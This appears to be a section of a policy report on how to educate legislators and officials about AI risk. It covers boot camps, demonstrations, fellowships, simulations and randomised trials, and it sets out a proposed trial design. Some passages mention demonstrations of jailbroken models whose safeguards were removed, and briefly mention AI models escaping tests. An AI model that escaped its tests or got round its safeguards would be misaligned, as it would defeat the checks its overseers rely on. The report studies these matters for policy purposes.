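Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a three-day boot camp for congressional staff each August. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for 10 to 12 August, lists 24 staffers, of whom eleven worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees. They had 15 sessions, most an hour long, and visited a robotics centre and a national laboratory. The evening speakers included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

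Only one of the 15 sessions was mainly about making AI systems safe. The sessions on governance, national security and AI agents probably touched on safety too, but the staff also covered health care, education, energy, robotics and the law. That breadth suits people who handle many issues, but it means three days at Stanford may include little more time on technical AI risk than a 45-minute briefing from ControlAI.

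The published evidence covers only attendance and satisfaction. During Joe Biden's presidency, Stanford HAI reported that 76 staffers had taken part so far and that applications had risen by 40% that year. One participant praised the camp for "a more nuanced understanding of AI’s potential and risks". Stanford HAI also said that some graduates had gone on to senior government jobs, but ambitious staff may be more likely both to apply and to be promoted. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of what staff learn or do differently afterwards.

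The boot camp reaches people close to decisions. At least nine of the 24 staffers in 2026 already handled AI policy, including one who worked for Jay Obernolte, who had released a draft bill on frontier models with a Democratic colleague two months earlier. Choosing participants by lottery would show whether the camp taught them anything. If Stanford drew 24 staffers from 48 suitable applicants, a test given to all 48 would reliably detect only a very large gain, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Combining four years of lotteries would reduce the smallest detectable gain to about 0.4, and other universities could add more participants. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that Johns Hopkins taught about 50 congressional staffers in one day and that Princeton held similar sessions.

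### Demonstrations and the reactions to them

Demonstrations let officials see or use an AI system instead of hearing about it. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety laws, organised an exhibition in a House of Representatives office building, where teams from 14 universities showed AI's dangers. Its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) says that Congressman Bill Foster and many staffers came. It also says the organisers were confident the exhibition would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation", but they gave no evidence that it had changed anyone's mind.

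CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers, personalises its demonstrations of fraud and disinformation for the people watching. Josh Lowenthal, a member of California's state assembly, told Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* that a session in Sacramento was "a wake-up call for policymakers". An Arizona official who had shown the material to county election officials said more people now told him, "Oh wow, I really get it now". Those people were reporting their own confidence, and nobody tested their understanding. CivAI says it has given over 100 briefings and wants people to "make better decisions", but it reports no measure of the decisions they make.

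In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to try AI models whose safeguards had been removed. Researchers from a government counterterrorism centre ran the session. As members came out, August Pfluger called it "really scary", and Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said easy access to such tools "just increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this" (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*).

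Some members were worried about AI before they saw the demonstration. At a different House event six days earlier, Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Comments made after a demonstration therefore can't show how much of the alarm was new.

A week after the demonstration, the committee's chairman helped launch an investigation into Chinese AI models, including some that anyone can download. The investigation might well have started without the demonstration. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) stresses a different concern, that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models. The White House had recently made the same accusation in a memo. OpenAI and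 Anthropic had discussed the memo in briefings to the committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

Anthropic also gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An aide told CyberScoop that it had reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies "responsibly access and deploy the most advanced U.S. models". Members who attended the terrorism researchers' session came away worried about AI in the wrong hands instead. Both reactions may be reasonable, but the choice of demonstration affects what officials take away.

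### Whether a vivid case informs or distorts

CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible because users can interact with" them. That is a fair claim about what an AI system can do. But the likelihood that the system will cause harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they could do the same harm without it, and how often they would succeed.

A demonstration can teach an official something true about the technology and still worsen their estimate of the risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that freely available models can give real help with some kind of attack, and puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 1% without that help and 2% with it. The official's overall estimate is then 1.5%. A demonstration that proves the models can help should raise it to 2%. An official who instead concludes that an attack is likely this year has a less accurate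 estimate than before.

People tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A frightening demonstration supplies such an example. Organisers also show demonstrations that work, so officials don't see how often a model failed to give useful help. Ogles was right that easier access raises the probability of misuse, but a demonstration of this kind doesn't show by how much.

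Still, a demonstration can correct an important factual mistake. An official who believes that nobody can remove a model's safeguards may support rules that rely on them entirely, and seeing a model with its safeguards removed should correct that belief. To find out which effect is stronger, organisers could ask officials before and after the session whether a model can do a particular thing, and how likely someone is to cause harm with it in the next year. A good session would greatly change their answers about what the model can do, but change their estimates of harm only as far as the evidence justifies.

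### A Harvard audience before and after

Organisers of a public lecture asked the audience for probabilities before and after it. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They were members of the public, not officials.

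In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The rise was larger among people who had known little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

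| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, but this matters less than in most before-and-after studies. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news can hardly explain the change. Demand effects are a more serious problem. The audience had just heard Soares argue that the risk is very high, and Soares and Kestin, who ran the survey, accept that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers. Anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

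The survey also did not test accuracy. It asked no factual questions, and nobody knows the right answer to its question about extinction. People became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had known a little beforehand. Soares and Kestin take this as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. It may be, but people who have just discovered a subject on which experts disagree widely have good reason to become less sure.

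The newcomers' estimates changed more in that hour than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's well-informed sceptics did in eight weeks. Like the policy brief trial, this suggests that the first speaker people hear has the most influence. An organiser could test how much the speaker matters by randomly assigning half the newcomers to hear an equally eloquent speaker who thinks the risk is low. If that half's estimates fell as far as the other half's rose, the audience would mostly have been following the speaker.

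### Playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It usually has 8 to 12 players, in four teams that represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to spend its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling a die, and describes how the world has changed.

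*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators thought players became more open to the possibility of drastic change from AI. They also saw players become less certain about how AI would develop, and humbler about strategy as rivals' actions wrecked their plans. If the facilitators were right, the game may have improved players' calibration, which few of the programmes for officials attempt.

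But the evidence about players' beliefs comes only from the observations of three people who designed the game, ran it and helped write the study. They describe these observations as impressions, and had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. In 2024 they said a separate study was using surveys and interviews to measure the effect on players. The players were also unlike most officials. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and the other groups included students, AI companies and think tanks but no category for government.

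Some of what players learn from the game is built into its rules. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might outpace their own expectations. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts. The players were lucky, because they would have learned the same lesson from the game if real progress had stalled.

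Other lessons come from the players' guesses about how governments and companies behave. No team ever delayed releasing the most powerful AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. But players lose nothing if an imaginary world ends badly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless said that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. Even the facilitators seem to have treated the games as evidence. Players tended to portray China as taking safety at least as seriously as the United States, and the facilitators became "more accepting" of China winning the race. However, most of those players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles.

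Research has not established how much players learn from wargames. Armed forces have long used them for training, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that games are thought to suit learning by experience. However, they found no authoritative review of the methods and relatively little academic work, partly because armed forces and think tanks keep much of what they know private. Long use shows that institutions value wargames, but not that players make better decisions later.

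Narrower exercises would be easier to score. The Center for AI Policy once had directors of emergency-call centres practise responding to deepfakes and other AI-generated threats (*Events*). An evaluator could count how many fake calls each director caught, then test them again six months later. Stanford HAI (2025) included a three-hour simulated National Security Council meeting in that year's boot camp, though the 2026 agenda has nothing similar. In such a simulation, an evaluator could record whether staff asked for the information they needed before acting.

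### Putting an expert in the office

Technical fellowships bring experts into government instead of training existing staff. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. These fellows can read new safety reports as soon as they come out, while a staffer who took a course has to remember the relevant lesson when a bill comes up months later, by which time the technology may have changed.

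Officials still have to know when to ask a technical fellow and whether to believe the answer, so they need some teaching themselves. Teaching officials and offering fellowships can overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, for example, mainly trains people who already work in government.

The evidence on fellows relates more directly to policy decisions than the evidence on boot camps, but it is mostly testimony. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, a former California legislator writes that all eight science fellows in their office made "substantial contributions to passing legislation". The legislator had a doctorate in astrophysics, so may have been unusually good at using scientific advice, and cannot know how the bills would have fared without the fellows. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science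 As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises a study of congressional staff and fellows, and its title suggests that much of Congress's use of science was tactical.

After disappointing trials of knowledge brokers, Sarkies and colleagues suggested that brokers may need to work inside an organisation, as fellows do. If more offices want a fellow than a programme can supply, the programme could assign fellows by lot. It could then ask outside experts to look for technical mistakes in each office's bills, without telling them which offices had a fellow.

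Outside groups can supply expertise too. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, reports 406 meetings with congressional offices and says that three offices accepted the group's edits to their bills. One kind of edit strengthened the powers of a safety office. This is instrumental use of advice, a step closer to policy than anything the boot camps or demonstrations have reported. But Green-Lowe could not name the offices, so nobody can check the claim, and none of the bills passed. Someone who opposed a powerful safety office would also say that strengthening it made the bill worse.

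Congress once had its own technical advisers on a much larger scale. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office produced about 750 assessments and other papers over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Committee leaders asked for reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with a former assistant director, compares the office's role to that of "a house inspector", who tells buyers what is wrong with a house and lets them decide whether to buy it.

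A Republican majority closed the office in 1995. Critics had called it partisan, unfocused and often too slow. Slowness would be a particular problem for AI, although Germany's equivalent office published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the closed office.

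It is hard to say whether the old office improved decisions, since a count of its reports measures only how much it produced. Sherwood Boehlert, who supported the office and chaired the House Science Committee, said at a 2006 hearing that Congress had often had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act, according to the American Institute of Physics. Records of hearings might show part of the office's effect. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses data on 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, which researchers could use to check whether committees turned more to industry witnesses after the office closed.

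### Who teaches, and who pays

AI companies have the most direct interest in what officials learn. OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several congressional committees and the White House within one week. Anthropic said that it regularly briefs congressional staff, and described this as part of an effort to explain what its models can do and what they mean for national security. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, objects to executives' suggestion that AI is too hard for Congress to grasp, calling it "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected officials to the companies. Officials need the information in these briefings, and often only the company has it, but they also need someone from outside the company at the briefing who can tell them what it left out.

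University courses are more independent, though not free of interests. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for most of an earlier Stanford boot camp, and the institute's policy director said that the policy division took no corporate money, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*. That addresses criticism of the funding but not of the speakers. Huang addressed the staffers in 2026, when Congress was taking an interest in rules on chip sales. Hammond says Nvidia's view on such rules is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". Universities also have an interest in research funding, and the welcome note to the staffers argued that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research.

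Some critics say technology fellowships have too many ties to industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on balance, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for staff it could hire itself.

Campaign groups face a different complaint. Green-Lowe recalls that news reports used to portray AI safety advocacy as a pet project of billionaires with vested interests. The Center for AI Policy responded by building relationships with journalists and recruiting student groups, so that it could claim to speak for the public. Green-Lowe says openly that the group wants to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws, although its press release about the exhibition called it a "nonpartisan research organization". A few donors can also decide which advocates officials hear from. In 2025 the group's usual donors declined to renew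 their support, and Green-Lowe warned that it would close within 30 days without new money.

CivAI answers the charge of advocacy by saying that it doesn't recommend particular policies and only wants officials to know what the technology can do now. This restraint makes its sessions easier to trust than a pitch for a bill. But sessions that mostly show AI's dangers still favour one side of the argument, much as the economics course for American judges influenced rulings without telling anyone how to rule.

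Public funding would avoid some of these conflicts. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, by Transformer's figures. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the office, thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. It would also depend on the goodwill of the politicians it advised, who could close it as they closed the original.

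## Which forms of AI-risk education are likely to change decisions

The one large experiment in which researchers approached legislators about AI measured only clicks and attendance. Anyone choosing between a boot camp, a fellowship and a briefing must therefore rely mainly on trials in other subjects, such as health, tax and education. Several teams have reviewed those trials.

### What the reviews found

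In the broadest search, Nduku and colleagues found 164 studies of attempts to increase policymakers' use of evidence, but only 18 compared people who received a programme with people who did not. Seven of the 18 measured whether policymakers used evidence, usually by asking them, and the researchers generally did not discuss what good use would look like. The reviewers rated six of the 18 as having a low risk of bias.

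The review sorted programmes by six mechanisms: making officials aware that evidence is useful, helping officials and researchers agree on which questions matter, giving officials easier access to evidence, putting officials in contact with researchers, teaching officials skills, and changing an organisation's structures and procedures. Its 18 studies mostly tested access, and a smaller number tested skills. None tested awareness or agreement, and none tested contact or structural changes on their own. A technical fellow works mainly through contact, so the review provides little evidence on fellowships.

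The reviewers call the case for skills training "very tentative". Three studies, from American public health departments and the Pakistani academy, found that the training helped, but the reviewers had concerns about bias in all three. Better access to evidence generally had small positive effects on what officials knew or understood. In one study, Rogger and Somani sent Ethiopian officials summaries of government data about the people they served. The officials' beliefs became more accurate, but nobody checked whether they then acted differently.

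According to the review's plain-language summary, programmes that use several mechanisms achieve better results, but according to its executive summary, the reviewers could not test this because few studies measured both skills and use. The Canadian trial is weak evidence against it, because departments with a broker as well as emails did no better than those with emails alone. Adding a newsletter and a fellow to an AI course may be sensible, but no trial has shown that the combination works better.

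In *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018) looked only at summaries. They found six randomised trials, two of which measured use, and concluded that summaries made little or no difference to it. This is weaker evidence against summaries than it sounds. One of the two was the Canadian trial, in which the email group did report more programmes. The other compared four versions of a brief on breast cancer screening and had no group without a brief, so it could show only whether one version worked better than another.

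The breast cancer trial found that legislators and their staff preferred different briefs. Legislators said they were most likely to use a brief with statewide data (4.1 on a five-point scale) and least likely to use one with a personal story (3.1). Staff said they were most likely to use the story (3.4) and least likely to use the data (2.5). The differences may be partly due to chance, since only 35% of those approached responded, but organisers should not assume that a brief written for a legislator will suit the staff member who reads it first.

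People can also find a summary clearer than a full review without understanding the evidence better. At a workshop in Kenya, health professionals who received a short narrative report found the evidence more accessible than did those who received only the full review, but they were no more likely to answer questions about it correctly. A feedback form that asks only whether an AI briefing was clear would therefore not show whether policymakers understood it.

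Trials reveal little about why a programme works. *What can we learn from interventions that aim to increase policy-makers' capacity*, by Haynes, Rowbotham and colleagues, is a realist review, which looks for the causes behind a result and the circumstances in which they operate. They reviewed 22 studies from 18 countries and judged that the most promising approaches were interactive workshops tailored to participants, supported by mentoring towards a goal, and genuine collaboration between officials and researchers. They present these conclusions as hypotheses. Four of the six authors worked at the Sax Institute, which ran the Sydney programme, so they knew the field well but also had some stake in it.

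In *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies*, Chapman, Pantoja and colleagues (2021) examined 27 earlier reviews on health officials and managers. They found that distributing evidence more widely did not increase its use, while teaching people to apply it had some positive effect. No strategy had enough evidence to meet their standard, and they rated 14 of the 27 reviews as critically low in quality.

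These conclusions are not fully independent, because the same few trials appear repeatedly in the reviews. Several reviews that agree may only be repeating one Canadian result. Achillini (2025), in *Promoting the use of research in policy, practice and among the public*, counted 74 recent reviews, of which 65 were about health and 27 covered policymakers. Those 27 reviews outnumber the controlled studies in the largest of them.

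### Three newer trials

The clearest example yet of confidence rising faster than knowledge comes from a British trial run after Nduku and colleagues ended their search in January 2023. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a five-day course that prepares civil service analysts to teach evaluation methods. The organisers randomly assigned 118 analysts to attend in July 2025 or wait. The course raised confidence by 0.92 standard deviations, but scores on a 27-question knowledge test rose by 0.22 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

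The course was meant to help experienced analysts teach, so a small gain in knowledge is unsurprising. The test may also have understated the gain, because the trained group took it under supervision while the control group answered online and could have looked things up. But if the organisers had asked only about confidence, they could not have known how little the analysts' knowledge had changed.

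Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, tested a two-hour online course for elected local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The course raised their statistical literacy and their willingness to pay for evidence, although political constraints still affected how they used the evidence. The 3,500 officials mentioned in the title answered a survey, but only 150 took part in the experiment. The researchers registered the trial in July 2026, about 18 months after it ended, so readers cannot check which outcomes they had planned to report.

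The third trial suggests that officials sometimes need a reminder more than they need evidence. Agte, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Evidence, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, studied school principals in the Dominican Republic. The education ministry had ordered schools to run a programme that had worked in an earlier trial, but only 37% of schools in the control group verifiably did so. Showing principals the research made no difference, and neither did small payments or offers of help. Reminder calls raised the share by 20 percentage points.

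The Brazilian mayors responded to research, probably because they were still free to choose. The Dominican principals already had their orders, so evidence in favour of the programme didn't give them a new decision to make. Similarly, an official who has already agreed to ask a company for its safety tests may need a timely reminder by phone more than another lecture.

### The cases side by side

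The table compares the main cases. A dash means that nobody measured the effect, and SD stands for standard deviations.

| Form | People | Outcome measured | Effect on confidence | Effect on decisions | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of capacity-building | Staff at six Sydney health agencies | Staff's own reports | +0.25 SD | More use of research to persuade; no clear change in policy content | Fair: random start dates, few agencies |
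| Seven emails | Canadian health departments | Programmes reported | – | 1.67 more programmes | Fair: randomised, one respondent each |
| Emails and a broker | Canadian health departments | Programmes reported | – | No gain | Fair: randomised, one respondent each |
| Econometrics course | About 200 Pakistani recruits | Exams, a hypothetical choice, budget requests | – | Twice as likely to request funds for a policy with trial evidence | Fair: randomised, but a researcher taught it |
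| Two-week economics course | US federal judges | Rulings and sentences | – | More rulings against agencies, harsher sentences | Fair: real decisions, not randomised |
| 45-minute session | Brazilian mayors | Use of tax reminder letters | – | +10 points among those who attended | Good: large and randomised, imprecise result |
| Matching with researchers | 96 US congressional offices | Research language in bills | – | More offices introduced bills citing research | Good: randomised, but quality unknown |
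| Briefings on particular bills | 76 US state legislators | Cosponsorship | – | From 8.1% to 13.5% of bills | Good: randomised by bill |
| Forecasting course | Graduate volunteers | Accuracy of forecasts | Less overconfidence | – | Strong: randomised, repeated over four years |
| Five-day evaluation course | 118 British analysts | Confidence, contacts, knowledge | +0.92 SD | – | Good: randomised, short follow-up |
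| Two-hour evidence course | 150 European politicians | Statistical literacy, demand for evidence | – | – | Fair: randomised, registered late |
| Reminder calls | Dominican school principals | Whether schools ran a programme | – | +20 points | Strong: randomised nationwide |
| Extinction-risk briefings | British parliamentarians | Signatures | – | 125 supporters, one bill | Weak: no comparison group |
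| AI boot camps and demonstrations | US legislators and staff | Attendance and comments | Some say they understand more | – | Very weak |
| AI race game | 43 groups, few of them officials | Facilitators' impressions | Players seemed less certain | – | Very weak |

Only the Sydney trial measured both confidence and the use of evidence in policy. Confidence rose, but the use of evidence did not clearly improve, so there is almost no evidence on whether officials who feel better prepared make better decisions. The AI programmes also have the weakest evaluation designs, although nothing about AI prevents better ones.

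### What the successes had in common

The clearest changes followed programmes that gave officials one specific thing to do, such as a letter for mayors to send or a bill for legislators to add their names to. Programmes that encouraged a general habit of using evidence had weaker results. Some of this difference may come from measurement, because it is easier to count letters than to detect a slightly better habit across hundreds of policy documents.

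Most of these officials also had the authority to act. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters without anyone's approval. Staff in the Sydney agencies had to win over their superiors, which fits the finding that they used research more to persuade. Authority alone is not enough. Australian hospital managers could have cut weekend therapy, but most did not want to.

Practice seems to matter when officials need a skill. The Pakistani recruits wrote graded essays on applying the methods in their own jobs, and the forecasters made scored predictions for months. The mayors had no practice, but a mayor doesn't need to learn statistics to send a letter already shown to work. An official reading a new AI safety report probably needs to know some statistics.

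It is harder to tell whether a trusted source makes a difference. The Brazilian mayors heard the evidence from their own association, and British parliamentarians signed more readily once colleagues had, but no trial in the table varied the source while keeping the message the same. Nduku and colleagues describe a study that did, with health officials in French-speaking Africa. The source mattered, but a local one did not always help. Officials were more likely to report using a policy brief from an African funder or an international organisation than one from a European or North American organisation, but they were less likely to use a brief from an African university than one from a European or North American university.

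The last shared feature is an organisation that asks for evidence. The *RCC EIPM pathfinding paper* (2025), written for a British government research programme, attributes weak use of evidence to politics, institutions and culture as well as to lack of skill. The Canadian emails seemed to work best in departments that already valued research. A staff member who takes an AI course will have few chances to use what they learned if their legislator never asks about test quality.

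The American judges do not fit this pattern well. Their course recommended no particular ruling, yet it shifted their decisions for years. They had wide discretion and heard many similar cases, so a changed outlook could affect many rulings. Long, serious teaching can evidently change decisions without a specific request, but the teacher has less control over which decisions change.

### Whether the findings carry over to AI risk

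AI risk differs from these subjects in ways that weaken some findings more than others. Most obviously, experts disagree about AI risk. The Brazilian instructor could say that reminder letters work, because several trials had found that they do. Nobody can say with the same confidence that licensing frontier models would prevent a catastrophe. A 45-minute session that tells officials what to do is therefore a poor model for AI, except on narrow points that experts accept.

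Zelizer's briefings are a better model, because they explained what a bill would change and what it would cost. Legislators who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and those who put it at 25% both need to know that a bill's definition of an incident leaves out models that escape from a test. Teaching officials to weigh evidence can also help whatever they think about long-term risk, since they can still learn to spot a weak test.

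A second difference is that AI policy has few effect sizes, meaning estimates of how much harm a measure would prevent. Spohn and colleagues found that effect sizes, local context and feasibility influenced American officials' recommendations most. An official choosing between an anti-fraud measure with an effect size and a testing rule without one may pick the anti-fraud measure for that reason alone. Showing options side by side should still help if the display includes the uncertainty of each estimate, but impact calculators do not transfer to the largest AI risks.

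Facts about AI also go out of date within months. Mayors could act on the tax evidence two years later because it was still true, whereas Anthropic revised its account of the Claude break-ins between July and September 2026. Methods last longer, and the Pakistani recruits still did better in exams four to six months after their course. Fellows can keep learning, and an adviser who calls again before a vote can correct an earlier briefing. But lasting lessons can also be wrong, as may have happened with some judges who applied an old theory of deterrence for decades.

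The people who teach officials about AI often want a particular policy or sell the technology. The earlier findings are no less likely to apply to their courses, but a course with a large effect could do more harm if its content is slanted. Pakistani recruits took up econometrics from one course and altruism from another, so a persuasive AI course could probably move officials towards either alarm or complacency. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting two teachers who disagree.

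The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of feedback on the largest harms. Forecasters improved on questions that closed after about 100 days. That finding should hold for questions such as whether a company will report another escape by June, but it does not extend to questions about extinction.

Some organisers may try to use imagination in place of feedback. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future policy. In two experiments with about 1,900 people, on cuts to science funding and on satellite cybersecurity, those who wrote such a story felt closer to the risk, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, than those who read one by an expert. Writing a story could help an official who ignores a serious risk because it seems remote. But the researchers measured how close a risk felt,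 not whether people judged it accurately, and the same method could probably make a far-fetched risk feel close too.

### Grading the forms of AI-risk education

The table grades each form by how likely it is to change officials' decisions and to improve them. Certainty is moderate where at least one randomised trial with officials measured something close to a real decision. It is low where the grade is based on evidence from volunteers, testimony or trials of a different kind of programme.

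| Form | Changes decisions? | Improves decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help on a particular bill or purchase, with follow-up | Yes, modestly (moderate certainty) | Probably, if the expert is accurate (low) |
| Course of several weeks on weighing evidence, with graded work | Yes (moderate) | Probably (low) |
| Technical fellow in the office | Probably (low) | Probably (low) |
| Short forecasting course with months of scored practice | Slightly (low) | Probably, on near-term questions (low) |
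| Boot camp of one to three days | Slightly (low) | Unclear (low) |
| Live demonstration | Probably changes priorities (low) | Could go either way (low) |
| Briefing that ends in a request for public support | Yes, for public positions (low) | Unclear (low) |
| Policy briefs and mass emails | Slightly at best (moderate) | Slightly at best (low) |
| Simulation | Unknown | Unknown |

Help with a particular decision ranks first because two randomised trials in American legislatures recorded changes in what legislators did, and the Brazilian session worked in a similar way. The effects were modest even on subjects with little opposition. On an AI bill that companies and campaigners are already fighting over, one more adviser may have a smaller effect than the five percentage points Zelizer measured.

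A longer course could improve many later decisions, and the Pakistani trial is the best evidence that officials can learn to respond to the strength of evidence. But the trial's course included two graded essays about a statistics book, which few senior legislators would write, so this kind of course suits civil service academies and new legislative staff better.

Fellows rank below that course only because the evidence for them is weaker. The brokers who failed in trials mostly visited or called from outside and encouraged other people to use research, whereas a fellow can correct a bill's technical definitions personally. That is a good reason to expect better results from fellows, but nobody has tested whether they get them.

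Forecasting practice has the strongest evidence that it improves judgement, although that evidence comes from volunteers. Officials should probably record their forecasts in private, because a committee member who must defend a forecast in front of colleagues may argue for it instead of revising it. In Christensen and Moynihan's study, members of the public relied less on their prior attitudes when they had to justify their evaluations of policy information, but politicians relied on them more.

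Boot camps have a low grade mainly because they cover too many subjects to spend long on any one skill. The politicians in Pereira and Zelizer's study gained some statistical literacy in two hours, so an AI boot camp could probably achieve more by spending one afternoon on how to read a safety test. But it could also leave staff wrongly confident that they can judge such tests, and the British result makes this a real concern.

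Demonstrations could improve or worsen officials' judgement because they can correct a false belief about what a model can do but still leave officials overestimating the chance of an attack. ControlAI's briefings clearly won public support, but they may have either improved or worsened supporters' judgement.

Briefs and mass emails cost so little that even a small effect could justify them. They are most likely to work when they reach an official who is about to make a decision on exactly that subject, as in Canada. Simulations might teach humility about predictions, which most courses neglect, but the only evidence for this comes from the game designers' own observations.

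### Designing a trial

Most of these grades would change after one good trial. Its size depends on what the researchers count. Suppose they want to detect a rise from 32% to 42% in the share of offices that ask AI companies for test results. These are roughly the figures from the Brazilian trial by Hjort and colleagues. With an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is approximately:

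n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share without the programme and p₂ is the share with it. The formula gives 362, and a slightly more exact version gives 365.

That assumes everyone invited attends. If only 38% do, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 3.8. Because the formula squares the difference, each group then needs about 2,430 people, or nearly 4,900 in all. Hardly any national legislature is that large. The House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress has 535. A study of US state legislators could be large enough, since there are roughly 7,300 of them.

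There are more civil servants than legislators to recruit for a trial. *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* describes a study that invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Tanzania, India and Peru to training on a website that summarises randomised trials. For legislatures, it is better to recruit staff as well as members and to randomly assign only people who have already signed up, so that most of those assigned to the course attend. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* describes a one-day AI boot camp for 35 California policymakers in December 2024. One trial could combine several such events.

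Studies that use scored questions also need fewer people than studies that use yes-or-no outcomes, because each person's answers provide more information. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people, which is 174 for a difference of 0.3. If everyone also takes a test beforehand, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, each group needs only about 89.

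A realistic trial might recruit 360 staff, 60 from each of six legislatures in different countries. The researchers should assign whole offices rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other. Trial planners often assume a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' results. With three staff per office, 360 people would then provide as much information as 300 unrelated people. If a fifth of the staff didn't answer the final questions, the trial could still detect an effect as small as about 0.26 standard deviations by taking scores on the earlier test into account. That is about half the gain Pakistani recruits made in their public policy exam.

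The control group should receive a course too. Pereira and Zelizer invited politicians to a series of courses on evidence and on public participation, and the politicians chose only a date. A computer then assigned each one to a session on evidence or to an equally long one on citizens' assemblies. An AI trial could offer a series on emerging technology, give half the offices the AI-risk course and the other half a course on data privacy, and swap them six months later. This combines a comparison course with a waiting list, so every office is eventually offered the AI-risk course.

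Just before the swap, an outside team would test everyone under the same conditions. The test should include facts about recent incidents, about 20 forecasts that resolve within months, and an exercise on weighing evidence. For the exercise, the team could show every official several examples of strong and weak evidence, in random order, and score how well each person tells them apart. This would take fewer people than showing half of each group strong evidence and the other half weak evidence. With that split, researchers would have to compare the gap between the halves in one group with the gap in the other to measure whether the course improves this skill, which takes about four times as many people as a simple comparison.

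Researchers can also measure behaviour without reminding people of the course. In *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer describe sending the politicians in their study an apparently unrelated invitation, seven months later, to join a platform that connects policymakers with researchers. An AI trial could send every office an offer of free technical advice on a bill and record who accepts.

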